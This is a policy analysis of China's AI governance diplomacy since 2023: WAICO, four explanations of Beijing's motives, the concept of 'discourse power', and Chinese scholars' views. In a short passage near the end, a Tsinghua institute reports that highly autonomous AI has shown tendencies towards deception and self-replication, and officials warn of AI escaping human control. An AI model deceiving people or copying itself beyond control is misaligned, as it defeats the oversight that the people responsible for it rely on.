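# Strategic motives behind China's AI governance diplomacy

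## China's proposals and the dispute over its motives

Since 2023 the Chinese government has made a series of proposals about how countries should govern artificial intelligence (AI) together. These began with a short statement of principles and have led to a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 states founded in July 2026. Nearly all of the proposals are public, so there is little dispute about their content, but analysts disagree about China's motives. Some think that Chinese leaders fear what advanced AI could do and want other countries' help in controlling it. Others think that China is seeking influence, or protecting its own AI industry from American restrictions, or that the proposals come from several ministries with different aims. The answer matters to other governments, which have to decide whether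 to join, negotiate or stay away.

### From a statement of principles to an organization

Xi Jinping, China's president, announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, in his opening speech to the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries that take part in China's overseas infrastructure programme. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) grouped the contents under development, security and governance. The full text, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), is about two pages long and is not binding. China asks developers to keep AI under human control and calls for a testing system based on levels of risk. It asserts that every country, whatever its size or social system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes "exclusive groups" that hold back other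 countries' AI and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It also supports discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI. Five days after the speech, China's ambassador forwarded the text to the UN Secretary-General in a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023).

China next went to the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote. On 1 July 2024 the Assembly adopted without a vote a China-led resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), which is also non-binding. Capacity-building here means helping poorer countries get the skills, equipment and institutions they need to use and regulate AI. Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI* (2024) reproduces the late-June draft,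 whose first sponsors included Algeria, Cuba, Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan. More than 140 countries had signed on by the time of adoption, according to Fortune (2024).

A year later, on 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), an annual meeting in Shanghai. China released its thirteen-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same event. Xi repeated the proposal to Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation leaders in South Korea on 1 November 2025, the first time he had put it to a summit of heads of government, as Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) records.

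The 29 founding states signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before the next WAIC opened. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. The ministry's announcement, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization, headquartered in Shanghai, that will promote cooperation and governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended, although WAICO is outside the UN system. TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that the founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, together with ten African and twelve Asian countries.

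Within weeks, Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam also joined, signing on 30 and 31 July, according to the ministry's notice *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Their signatures brought the total to 37. ChinaTechNews' *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, put the total at 38 by 19 August, and Chinese officials and newspapers were still giving that figure in mid-November. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) records, making China the first member to do so.

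WAICO's announced programme is so far mostly about access to AI. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua three days after the signing, lists three initial priorities. The first is capacity-building. The second is matching countries that have AI technology with countries that want it, including through shared open-source projects, and the third is supporting the UN and a fairer system of governance. The list does not include work on the safety of AI systems, though safety is among WAICO's broader objectives in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (RCC, 2026), a notice from a body of communications authorities in post-Soviet states.

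### Four explanations

China's 2024 resolution had already divided observers. Fortune treated it, alongside an American resolution of March 2024 on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, as a sign that the two rivals were cooperating even though each was determined to lead. Bloomberg (2024) emphasized the rivalry, with each country trying to write the rules and cast the other as destabilizing. Both accounts had the same facts. China co-sponsored the American text at the last minute, which could reflect cooperation or a concern that it would look bad to be missing from a list of more than 110 sponsors.

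According to the safety explanation, Chinese leaders believe some dangers of AI are real and too large for one country to handle. These include misuse by terrorists and criminals, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts against human intentions and nobody can correct or stop it. The Initiative mentions both. When Xi opened WAIC on 17 July 2026, he asked how humans can get along with thinking machines and how to ensure security once algorithms take part in decisions, according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). If this explanation is right, China's proposals are an opportunity to reach agreements that would make everyone safer, including China's rivals.

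Those who see China's proposals as a bid for influence and legitimacy point out that they are aimed mainly at the Global South, the developing and emerging countries that have little say in US-led groups such as the G7. In the same speech, Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years, application centres with six regional organizations, and access for 30 countries to a Chinese weather-warning system. TNW, citing Reuters, quotes an Asian diplomat as saying that China "portrays itself as speaking up for developing countries". In this view, China seeks votes, goodwill, a leading role, and what Chinese political writers call international discourse power (huayuquan), a country's ability to be heard and to shape the rules that others accept.

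The Initiative's passages about exclusive groups and coercive measures suggest a more defensive motive. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and the Initiative's objections to blocked supply chains very likely refer to those restrictions. Xi's call in July 2026 to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" fits this reading, since the United States justifies the restrictions on national security grounds. On this reading, China is using governance diplomacy to make the restrictions look illegitimate, keep foreign markets open to Chinese models, and prevent international rules that might slow its own companies.

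The last explanation is that "China" may not want any one thing. On 17 July 2026, the day after the foreign minister signed the WAICO agreement, two other parts of the government released their own international AI plans at the Shanghai conference. 刘 (2026) reported in *《人工智能合作发展行动计划》公布* that the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, published a plan with eight lines of action, including data supply, computing power, open-source software and technical standards. 周 and 杨 (2026) reported in *《国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划》发布* that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversaw a separate plan on AI ethics. An agency may simply want its own programme, with the budget and foreign contacts that come with it. But both plans came out at an event the president opened, so they could equally reflect a division of labour and are weak evidence by themselves.

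All four explanations can be partly true. China's offer to share open-source AI with poorer countries may help them, but it also earns China gratitude, spreads Chinese technology, and gives several agencies something to run. A leader who sincerely worries about losing control of AI can also want China to write the rules on it. Other governments usually need to know how much weight each aim carries when two of them conflict, for instance when a safety rule would slow a Chinese company or open a Chinese laboratory to foreigners.

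### One word for safety and security

Much of the argument over Chinese texts is about the meaning of one word, *anquan* (安全). It covers both "safety", which in English mostly concerns accidents and unintended harm, and "security", which mostly concerns enemies. It also appears in the Chinese terms for cybersecurity, national security and political security, the last of which includes protecting Communist Party rule.

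The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safe" or "secure", so translators have to pick one each time. According to the Chinese wording in 新华社's *成立世界人工智能合作组织协定签署仪式在上海举行* (2026), the WAICO agreement commits its members to AI that is beneficial, *anquan* and fair. The foreign ministry's English version of the agreement uses "safe", while its English version of the 2023 Initiative uses "secure" in a similar list. This difference in the English wording is not evidence that China moved from security towards safety in those three years.

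The context does not always show whether *anquan* means safety or security. In 刘's summary of the planning agency's programme, one line of action covers a joint mechanism for governing AI *anquan*, the exchange of information on threats to network *anquan*, and the prevention of misuse. This could include cooperation on accidents and loss of control, but also cooperation between police and censors.

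It is more reliable to look at the concrete danger a passage names than at the word itself. When China writes in the Initiative that AI must remain under human control, or that developers should make it more explainable and predictable, the danger is the machine's behaviour. In the same two pages, China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or to interfere in other countries' "social systems", which are political dangers.

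### What it means for a state to have a motive

A state has no mind, so "China wants" is shorthand for one of two things. It can mean the reasons that moved the people who made a decision, such as Xi, the officials who drafted the text for him, and the diplomats who chose the venue. Outsiders seldom learn those reasons, which may differ from person to person. It can also mean the aim that best predicts what the state does across many situations, whatever anyone privately thought. The second meaning is more useful here because observers can check it, and because a foreign government needs to know how China will act far more than how Chinese officials feel.

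In this second sense, a claim about motive is about what would happen in different circumstances. Suppose WAICO had attracted few developing countries, but the United States had joined, and it and China had accepted common tests for their most capable models. A government motivated mainly by safety would consider that a great success, while one that mainly wanted to lead the Global South would be disappointed.

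Public statements are weak evidence of China's motives, because a government can say the same things whatever its aim. China's leaders will speak about keeping AI under human control if they fear losing control of it, but also if they want followers, who like to hear it. The same goes for declarations of good faith. *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said on 9 November 2026 that China's early ratification of the WAICO agreement showed its sincerity, but he would presumably have said so whatever China's motives.

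A government's statements are a poor way to tell one motive from another. They do show which commitments it is willing to have others cite against it, and a sudden change in them may be informative.

### Costly signals

Actions can be better evidence of a state's intentions than statements, if they are costly signals. A costly signal is an act that a state would be unlikely to take unless it held the intention the act suggests. The state may give something up immediately, such as money or a secret, or it may risk a heavy penalty later, as when it signs a treaty with inspections that could catch it cheating.

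A simplified example can illustrate this, using invented numbers because nobody has measured the real ones. It assumes that China's main motive is either safety or influence, and that an observer considers each 50% likely. This is like imagining 200 governments in China's position, 100 motivated mainly by safety and 100 by influence.

Suppose that 100 governments care mainly about safety, 100 have another main motive, and each has a 90% chance of giving a speech on AI safety. About 90 of each kind would give the speech, so half of the governments giving it would care mainly about safety. That is the same share as among all 200, so the speech gives an observer no evidence about which motive a government has.

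Suppose next that a government would accept foreign inspections of its AI laboratories with 40% probability if safety were its main motive, and with 10% if influence were. Forty governments of the first kind accept, and ten of the second. Of the 50 that accept, 40 care mainly about safety, so the observer should now put the probability of a safety motive at 80%. The general rule (Bayes' theorem, in the form that uses odds) is

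odds after the act = odds before × (probability of the act under one motive ÷ its probability under the other)

The ratio in brackets is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1 for the speech and 0.4 ÷ 0.1 = 4 for the inspections. A sceptic who began at 20% would have odds of 1 to 4, which the inspections would raise to even. The result also depends on the starting point, so two people who agree on the ratio for an act can still disagree about China's motives.

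The rule also applies when a government refuses inspections. With the same numbers, 60 of the safety-minded governments and 90 of the others refuse, which lowers the probability of a safety motive from 50% to 40%. A refusal is much weaker evidence than an acceptance because states have many reasons to keep foreigners out of their laboratories. Critics who treat every Chinese refusal as proof of bad faith are therefore overstating the evidence.

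An expensive act is evidence of sincere concern about accidents only if a government with that concern would be more likely to do it than one seeking influence. Hosting WAICO will require money and diplomatic effort from China, but a government seeking influence would gladly provide both, perhaps more gladly than one worried about accidents. Hosting could therefore well be evidence that China is seeking influence.

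Ratification also does not reveal China's motive. *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary that the Economic Daily (经济日报) republished from the Guangming Daily, cites China's speed in ratifying as proof that the organization is more than decoration. This is a fair reply to the charge of empty show, since a government that wanted only a ceremony would not have needed to ratify. But China would want the organization to exist, and would ratify, whether it sought safety, influence or protection for its industry.

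The terms of membership weaken the signal further. 孙 and 周 reported that joining will place no "unnecessary" restrictions on a country's AI development and will not affect its cooperation with others. Those terms probably helped to bring in 38 members, but they also mean that neither China nor any other member has yet given up much by joining. Better evidence would come from acts that hurt one of China's other aims, such as opening a laboratory to outside testers, reporting a dangerous failure in a Chinese model, or accepting a limit that also binds Chinese companies. China could make or turn down such an offer in the official AI talks that Beijing and Washington were preparing in July 2026.

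## International discourse power in Chinese political writing

Since 2013 Xi has repeatedly told officials to strengthen China's international discourse power (*huayuquan*). Many foreign analysts treat the phrase as a statement of China's goals, and the view that China is seeking influence rests partly on it. But the term is ambiguous, and Chinese authors disagree about what it means and how a country gains such power.

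### A right or a power

The first part of the term, *huayu* (话语), means speech, or discourse in the academic sense of the ideas and vocabulary people use to discuss a subject. The last character, *quan* (权), is short for either of two words pronounced *quanli*, one meaning a right (权利) and the other power (权力). DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022), an entry from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, explains that the term does not specify which one a writer means. Translators therefore choose between "right to speak" and "discourse power".

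Translating *quan* as "right" or "power" can change the meaning of a sentence. In 2010 Lu Wei, then vice-director of Xinhua and later China's chief internet regulator, wrote that China's role was to ensure that "every country has equal discourse power". If *quan* means a right, Lu was asking for every country to have a fair chance to speak, with others free to ignore it. If it means power, he wanted every country to have the same influence over what the world believes, which would require the United States and Europe to lose a great deal of theirs. Lu defines the term in the same article as the influence of a country's speech in the world, which fits the second, far more radical reading. That goal is hard to picture, since nobody can guarantee that the world will listen as closely to Togo as to the United States.

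Zhang Zhizhou, a professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, explicitly argued for "power" over "right". In a 2017 article for the Central Party School's newspaper, Zhang wrote that China already has the right to express itself internationally and legitimate channels for doing so, but must strengthen its discourse *power*. Zhang wrote out the full word for power to prevent misunderstanding. If the word were "right", the argument would contradict itself, because China would be short of a right that Zhang had just said it has.

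Most Chinese writing on international affairs is closer to Zhang and emphasizes influence and control rather than entitlement, according to the glossary of the Center for Strategic Translation, which translates Chinese political texts. But Leksyutina and You (2023), who surveyed the Chinese literature in *The Concept of International Discourse Power in China's Foreign Policy Ideology*, found authors who define the term as a right, a power, an ability, or some mixture of these. Jiang Shixue calls it each country's right to spread its own discourse. Sun Jisheng's definition combines a country's right to representation and votes with the influence its words have once it uses that right.

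### From art criticism to party documents

The earliest uses of the term concerned the arts and business rather than diplomacy. Leksyutina and You trace it to a 1994 article on Chinese aesthetics, whose authors complained that some critics wrote merely to gain discourse power quickly. DigiChina cites a study that dates its origin to the late 1990s. Chen's *Discourse Power*, an entry in the China Media Project's dictionary, records that a People's Daily commentary used the term about Western dominance in the arts in 2000 and that Xinhua used it about Chinese carmakers in 2003. Also in 2003, Ruan Jianping published what was probably the first Chinese article to apply it to the international order.

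Academic use of the term "international discourse power" grew quickly from 2004. In China's main journal database, Leksyutina and You found a few dozen articles a year on the subject in the early 2000s, more than 100 a year from 2012, and 576 in 2022.

Politicians also adopted the phrase. In November 2006 Li Changchun, a member of the party's top leadership body, told a meeting of writers and artists that China should fight for international discourse power. Chen writes that after unrest in Tibet in 2008 drew heavy foreign criticism, more and more officials and scholars blamed the criticism on China's weak discourse power. This explanation was convenient because it turned a complaint about human rights into a communication problem. The earliest official document DigiChina found that uses the term is from 2011. In it, the party's Central Committee listed discourse power among the ways to promote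 Chinese culture abroad.

Xi Jinping took up the idea of discourse power in 2013, at a national conference on propaganda and ideology. He said that the major Western media control global public opinion and that "the West is strong and we are weak". He said China should respond by telling its story well and strengthening its discourse power.

Xi has since stated the goal more precisely. At a Politburo study session in May 2021, and again at the party congress of October 2022, he called for discourse power that matches China's overall national strength and international status. This differs from Lu Wei's principle, which would give every country an equal say, even one as small as Dominica, because Xi's would give stronger countries more. For now, both principles support seeking more discourse power for China, because Chinese leaders think their country has less than its share by either measure.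 The two would conflict if China ever had more than an equal share and had to decide whether to keep seeking more.

### Party tradition or a wish for equal standing

Scholars also disagree about where the idea came from. In *China's Rise and Its Discursive Power Strategy* (2016), Kejin Zhao of Tsinghua University concludes from party documents and interviews with mainstream Chinese scholars that the Communist Party has pursued discourse power as a principle since its founding in 1921. Zhao rejects the common explanation that China wants discourse power simply because it has become rich. The evidence includes the party's insistence in 1935 on independence from the Comintern (Moscow's organization of communist parties) and Mao's later quarrels with the Soviet Union over who understood Marxism correctly. In Zhao's account, leaders suppressed this tradition after 1978, when China kept a low profile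 abroad, and it returned around 2009.

In a 2015 paper that DigiChina summarizes, the political scientist Wang Hung-jen traced the term "discourse power" through Chinese academic articles published between 1978 and 2012. Around 2004 and 2005, many of the articles were about China's entry into international society. From 2007 and 2008, they turned to soft power and building a positive national image. Wang interprets the shift as a wish for others to see China as the equal of the United States.

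Both methods have a weakness. Zhao applies a recent term to people who did not use it, so the history shows at most that the party has long cared about making its own doctrine. Zhao also concedes that the change around 2009 came with China's rise to second-largest economy, as the explanation Zhao rejects would predict. Wang can date the vocabulary much better, but the articles are by academics, who may have been following a fashion or their funders, so they are poor evidence of what leaders wanted.

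The two accounts are compatible, since an old concern can be given a new name, but they suggest different futures. If Wang is right, recognition as an equal might satisfy China. Zhao expects China to go further and create a new political model, because the party has never been content to follow someone else's doctrine.

### How strength is supposed to become influence

Chinese authors mostly start by asking why other countries still judge China by standards it did not write, even though its economy and armed forces have grown enormously. Ruan gave an early answer in a 2003 article, which Leksyutina and You summarize. Ruan argued that an international order lasts only if other states accept its values and see their interests reflected in its institutions. Great powers therefore describe their own interests as those of all humanity, and if other states accept this description, the great powers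 no longer need to coerce them.

Zhao breaks the process into three elements. "Power facts" are a country's material position, which gives it the standing to uphold or overturn an order. "Shared rules" determine who gets what. "Social practice", which includes diplomacy and institution-building, turns strength into rules that others follow. Zhao does not explain how to measure any of these, so almost any success or failure would fit the theory.

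Zhang Zhizhou argues in *增强中国在国际规则制定中的话语权* (Strengthening China's Discourse Power in International Rule-Making) that states compete to write international rules because those rules divide benefits among countries, determine the role each can play, and set the standard for judging whether its conduct is legitimate. Chinese authors call the advantage gained from writing the rules institutional discourse power. One of them, Li Qiang, points out that whoever designs an institution can build its preferences into the conditions of membership and the weight of each vote. By this reasoning, a country that founds and hosts a body such as WAICO gains more than one that argues well in a body run by others.

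The phrase "three evil forces", meaning terrorism, separatism and extremism, is the best worked example. China co-founded the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security body with Russia and Central Asian states, and got the phrase into the organization's documents. According to Leksyutina and You, Beijing could then present its measures against Uyghurs it accused of terrorism as applying a shared rule, which helped to legitimize the measures abroad. It is less clear how much of this was due to China's influence, because Russia was fighting separatists in Chechnya when the organization began and had its own reasons to favour the phrase.

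Other supposed successes are less convincing. A commentary in The Japan Times (2021) took the spread of "ecological civilization", a slogan associated with Xi, at that year's UN climate conference as a sign of China's growing discourse power. Chinese researchers also count UN resolutions that contain Xi's phrase "community of common destiny for mankind" as successes. Diplomats can accept a host's or a partner's slogan without giving anything up, and neither example shows that any government changed its policy.

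Authors also disagree about how much material strength discourse power requires. Wang Lu and Wu Qian (2017) of Xiamen University, in *试析大国崛起中的中国话语权建构*, recommend raising soft power by building hard power. Zhao replies that the Vatican has more discursive power than Italy, and that the United States greatly expanded its broadcasting to the Middle East after 2001 while anti-American hostility there grew. Li Qiang adds the moral condition that a country's proposals win wide support when its interests coincide with everyone's. So a government that wanted only discourse power would still have a reason to offer other countries something useful, and perhaps to take a real global danger seriously.

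### Foucault, Mao and soft power

Much of this vocabulary comes from the French philosopher Michel Foucault. In his work, discourse includes the unwritten rules that determine what counts as knowledge in a society and who may speak with authority, such as doctors when they decide who is mad. Chinese authors apply this to states, arguing that the West has made its own ideas about democracy and human rights look like neutral standards that other governments then have to meet. But Foucault thought that power runs through relationships and nobody owns it, whereas most of the Chinese writing treats discourse power as something a state can own, lack, or take from a rival. This makes the idea far more useful to a government, which can then adopt policies to gain more discourse power.

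The other influence is Mao, who denied that a neutral public debate was possible, since every idea served some class or political programme. Party writers likewise treat "universal values" as an instrument of American power, and the Center for Strategic Translation notes that they regard the Soviet collapse as a warning. Discourse power is therefore partly defensive, because a party that cannot answer foreign ideas abroad may also lose the argument at home. Cao Jianwen, an editor in the theory department of the Guangming Daily, calls the contest over discourse power essentially a contest of ideologies.

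Discourse power resembles soft power, the political scientist Joseph Nye's term for the ability to get what one wants by attracting others, without threats or payment. Some Chinese texts class discourse power as a kind of soft power, and CCP Watch (2018) considered "soft power with Chinese characteristics" a rough analogy. But a country can have discourse power without being liked. A government that detests the United States may still defend its own record in the language of human rights, and thereby accept a standard that America did much to spread. Discourse power can also involve coercion. China Media Project (2017) described an uneasy mixture of coercion and attraction in China's version of soft power, while the country's internet regulator was purging scores of entertainment accounts and websites in the name of socialist values.

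### Evidence of a plan, or a stock phrase

*Chinese Discourse Power* (Thibaut 2022), a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, makes the most thorough case for reading the term as a plan. Thibaut finds two components in the Chinese writing. The "power to speak" is the ability to put forward a coherent vision of world order, and the "power to be heard" is the ability to get foreign audiences to accept it. She concludes that China is following a disciplined strategy whose ultimate goal is an alternative international order with China at its centre. In support, she cites Xi's speeches, a 2017 Central Party School guide that urged China to lead the building of a "new world order", and a reorganization that put the bodies responsible for this work under closer party control.

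Part of this is well supported. China's leadership wants more influence over international norms, has said so for over a decade, and has assigned organizations to the task. Some Chinese scholars go further. Leksyutina and You cite one article that describes the struggle for discourse power as fundamentally a struggle for dominance over how the international order is made, maintained and revised.

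The evidence that China wants a China-centred order is much weaker than the evidence that it wants more influence. Thibaut relies heavily on academics because, she argues, the party commissions their research and uses it to make policy. Her example is a paper by a Central Party School professor, funded by a foundation that a party department supervises. This shows that the party pays for such writing, but not that leaders adopt its conclusions. Other academics want something milder. Sun Yingchun (2018), in *全球伦理与国际话语权*, argues that shared global ethics set the limits of legitimate competition for discourse power. Zhang Zhizhou, who is not generally conciliatory on this subject, thinks that Chinese discourse must absorb Western values to win wide recognition.

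Thibaut also qualifies her argument. She writes that China does not mind what political system its partners have, and that its policies often result from bargaining between ministries, companies and provinces, although the top leadership decides ideological questions. Zhao was blunter in 2016, writing that the leadership's descriptions of discourse power were vague, that diplomats and propaganda officials understood it differently, and that poor coordination led to contradictory behaviour. The later reorganization may have reduced the confusion.

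"Discourse power" also has everyday uses that don't refer to a new world order. DigiChina quotes a vice-president of the carmaker Geely, who said that Chinese manufacturers would gain discourse power by mastering key technologies. A project manager at an aircraft maintenance company had "earned the right to speak" by inventing a way to renovate cabins. A physicist wanted better Chinese journals for the sake of "academic discourse power".

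Experts also tend to attribute discourse power to their own field. In Zhao's survey, many journalism scholars think it comes from control of the media, while scholars of Marxism emphasize ideology. Zhang Kangle (2022), a legal researcher at Peking University, recommends international law in *增强国际话语权的国际法路径研究*, and Zhang Ji and Fang Jiongsheng (2018) recommend better think tanks in *中国外交安全智库国际话语权分析*. In a 2010 article for the party journal Qiushi (translated in part in Chinascope's *China's Discourse Right on Financial Market Information*), a Xinhua executive argued that China's discourse power depended on collecting and spreading financial information, and offered Xinhua 08, a financial data service that Xinhua sells, as the solution. The executive complained that on a random day the only Chinese news on a major Wall Street platform had been a mining accident.

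Still, "discourse power" can be a cliché in a car company's interview and a real goal in a Politburo speech. The word "international" and the identity of the speaker usually distinguish the two uses. When Xi uses the phrase about China's place in the world, it is good evidence that he wants China to have more say over norms, but little evidence of which norms or what he would give up to get them.

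### The phrase in a text about AI

Chinese officials who write about AI governance have a reason to mention discourse power whatever they are proposing, because the phrase links the proposal to one of Xi's priorities, which helps it get approval and funding. An official who mainly feared losing control of AI would be nearly as likely to use the phrase as one who mainly wanted followers in the Global South. Its use, like a speech on AI safety, is therefore very weak evidence of which motive an official has.

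Using the phrase "international discourse power" shows that a writer sees rule-making as a competition and expects readers to count influence as a benefit. That is evidence against the idea that safety is China's only motive, but few people hold that view. The phrase is more informative in a leader's instructions to officials than in an article by a professor, who may have included it to attract a grant.

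Translators sometimes use "voice" for both *huayuquan* and *fayanquan* (发言权), an ordinary term for the right to speak at a meeting, so readers need the Chinese text to tell which one a speaker used. Xi used *fayanquan* at Davos in 2017 when he spoke of giving developing countries more representation and "voice". The absence of *huayuquan* from a document for foreign readers doesn't mean that China has no interest in influence, since few governments tell people that they hope to influence them.

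A passage is better evidence of motive when its author has to choose between safety and influence. If an author argued internally that China should accept a safety rule written by others, even though they would get the credit, that would suggest safety came first. Arguing against a sound rule because Americans had proposed it would suggest that influence came first, even if the author didn't mention discourse power.

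## What Chinese officials and scholars say China should want

Most Chinese authors who write about AI governance want China to play an active part in it, and many object to American chip restrictions. But China's money and diplomatic attention are limited, and these authors disagree about where to direct them. Some would give priority to winning over developing countries, others to reaching agreements with Washington. They also disagree about how seriously to take the dangers of advanced AI, and about what leading would achieve.

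### Ma Xinmin's four contests

In April 2024 Ma Xinmin, legal adviser to the foreign ministry and head of its treaty and law department, gave the keynote at a conference of international lawyers in Hangzhou. More than 1,400 people from universities, government agencies, police bodies and law firms attended, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024). A blogger who used to practise international law published the speech's passage on AI in Chinese and English in Geopolitechs' *Legal adviser of China's foreign ministry*.

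Most of the passage surveys existing law. Ma said that AI brings risks that are hard to foresee, that the principles of the UN Charter are the foundation for governing it, and that a draft Council of Europe convention might become the first AI treaty. He also said that global AI governance needs to handle four *zheng* (争, "contests" or "disputes") in a balanced way. These are over who leads governance, over ideas about regulation, between data sovereignty and data sharing, and between AI development, national security and human rights.

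The blogger translates *zheng* as "battle" and sees a traditional Chinese "battle mindset" in the list. The blogger also tentatively suggests that the first battle is about whether the United States or China, the West or the East, will lead, though Ma named no countries. *Zheng* can mean a fight, but also a contest or an argument, and the milder meanings fit the last item much better, since every government has to weigh development against security and rights. Ma also spoke of balancing the four, which doesn't fit well with the idea of battles to be won.

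The sentence shows that a senior official considered leadership of AI governance to be contested, and he listed it first. He did not tell his audience of Chinese lawyers that China must win the contest.

### Winning third countries

Di Dongsheng, a professor and deputy dean at Renmin University's School of International Studies in Beijing, is much blunter. He has frequent exchanges with officials at the foreign ministry, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry. In September 2025 he argued in *China's AI Strategy* that other countries' markets will decide the competition with the United States. More than six billion people live outside the two countries, and he argued that whichever side's AI learns from their data and earns money from them will improve faster.

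Di therefore wants China to use subsidies, financial support and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, from driverless cars to military systems. He says China should capture these markets early by selling at low prices, "even at a loss if necessary", an approach he calls a land-grabbing mentality.

Di also likens China's open-source AI to Mao's strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", in which the communists built up their strength in rural areas before challenging the centre. Free Chinese models attract developers in other countries and undercut American companies that hope for a monopoly. Di introduces the comparison with "if I understand correctly" and is describing the effect of what Chinese companies were already doing, though a foreign reader could easily mistake it for a description of a state plan. The essay also advises investors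 to move into gold, silver and renminbi, which policy documents don't usually do.

Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, is more doubtful about what China can expect from developing countries. She too is close to the government. Fudan's Institute of International Studies describes itself as a "Key Cooperative Research Institute" of the foreign ministry on its web page for Cai (2024), *International Competition and Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence*. In *分化的南方* (The Divided South), Cai and Guan Hang (2026) warn against "Southern romanticism", which they describe as celebrating developing countries' right to speak while overlooking how much their abilities and interests differ.

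Cai and Guan think the Global South is unlikely to become an organized "third pole" soon, and expect loose cooperation on particular problems, such as affordable computing power. Their evidence is mostly that the Global South has limited resources and that its governments tend not to pick a side. Africa has about 260 data centres, against 4,438 in the United States. A typical government might model its data protection law on the European Union's, buy cloud services and models from American companies, and accept Chinese help with infrastructure.

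Cai and Guan are also less impressed by free models than Di is. A government that downloads one still needs chips and engineers to run it, and usually cannot inspect the training data. They recommend that contracts with foreign partners include clauses against lock-in, so that a developing country can change suppliers. Chinese technology, though affordable, also brings a risk of dependence, which they think countries should assess case by case.

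Di's plan conflicts with this advice because selling at a loss makes commercial sense only if customers stay. Clauses that let customers leave would make Chinese AI more welcome abroad but the subsidies harder to recover. A government could accept that if it mainly wanted to help developing countries or earn their goodwill, but not if it wanted to capture their markets.

### Talking to Washington

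Other scholars put more emphasis on the United States. Sun Chenghao works at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The talks began in 2019, according to CISS. In ChinaVoice's *Beyond the AI Race* (2026), a podcast he hosts, Sun listed dangers that neither country can fully manage alone, including military AI, its connection with nuclear weapons, misuse by non-state groups, and frontier AI.

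Xi and President Donald Trump had agreed in May 2026 to open official talks on AI. Sun wanted the talks to pursue modest aims, such as channels for reducing risk and some basic common understandings, and to leave aside the wider technological competition. People who organize dialogues with Americans are likely to recommend more dialogue, but Sun's aims are realistic.

Sun's guest, Yao Xu, secretary-general of Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, wanted to combine the two approaches. Yao proposed that China and the United States jointly supply developing countries with safety tests, toolkits and training. This would give the two powers a practical project to work on and give poorer countries less reason to see safety rules as a barrier to keep them out.

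The difficulty is that each country would be helping the other to gain influence. Yao and colleagues write in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (2026) that China and the United States both want to turn their domestic testing and compliance rules into international ones, to attract third countries into their "respective ecosystems". Chinese officials readily say this about the United States, but Yao's team, at a Chinese university, says it about China as well.

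Some Chinese scholars also see value in bodies that the United States leads. In November 2024, before an American-hosted meeting of national AI safety institutes, *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻* (CISS, 2024) predicted that the meeting would lead global AI governance in a new direction, and did not dismiss it as an exclusive club. The prediction falls well short of recommending that China join, but it suggests that Chinese experts can judge a Western initiative on its content.

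### Shared danger or pretext

Xue Lan is dean of Schwarzman College and of the Institute for AI International Governance, both at Tsinghua. The institute is one of several that emerged to give "intellectual support" to China's part in AI governance, according to *Shaping AI's Future?*, an academic survey of Chinese writing up to 2021. At the end of July 2026 the party newspaper People's Daily published an interview with Xue, which Pekingnology (2026) translated. He divided the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control, and effects on society as a whole, and called loss of control the most concerning.

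Xue thinks that misuse and loss of control have already begun to appear. The Institute for AI International Governance likewise reports that highly autonomous AI has shown tendencies towards deception and self-replication. In the interview, Xue worried that nobody could know how capable AI would become if it kept improving itself without human engineers, and he said that this stage "must be avoided". When the interviewer asked whether a pause in development could work, Xue described the danger but did not say whether China should support one.

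Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, said in March 2026 that humans must firmly prevent AI from gaining the ability to escape their control, and that this requires international cooperation (summarized in China Development Research Foundation, *人工智能治理*, 2026).

Di, by contrast, thinks superintelligence may never arrive. He calls the hope for it a placebo for American companies that are losing ground to Chinese ones. Timing may explain some of the difference, since Di wrote ten months before Xue's interview and AI advanced very quickly in that period. But a government that shared Di's opinion would have little reason to give anything up for an agreement on loss of control. He worries about unemployment, inequality and social conflict, which China could largely address at home.

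The complaint that Washington uses *anquan* as a pretext for holding China back is mostly about national security and much less about accidents. Yao and colleagues use the word "containment" for American chip controls and technology alliances. They seem to disapprove of Western governments giving AI safety less weight, and they mention that Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes. They call safety a potential "common denominator" and suggest starting with shared tests and incident reports because these are less politically sensitive. They therefore probably don't see AI safety as a Western device for restraining China.

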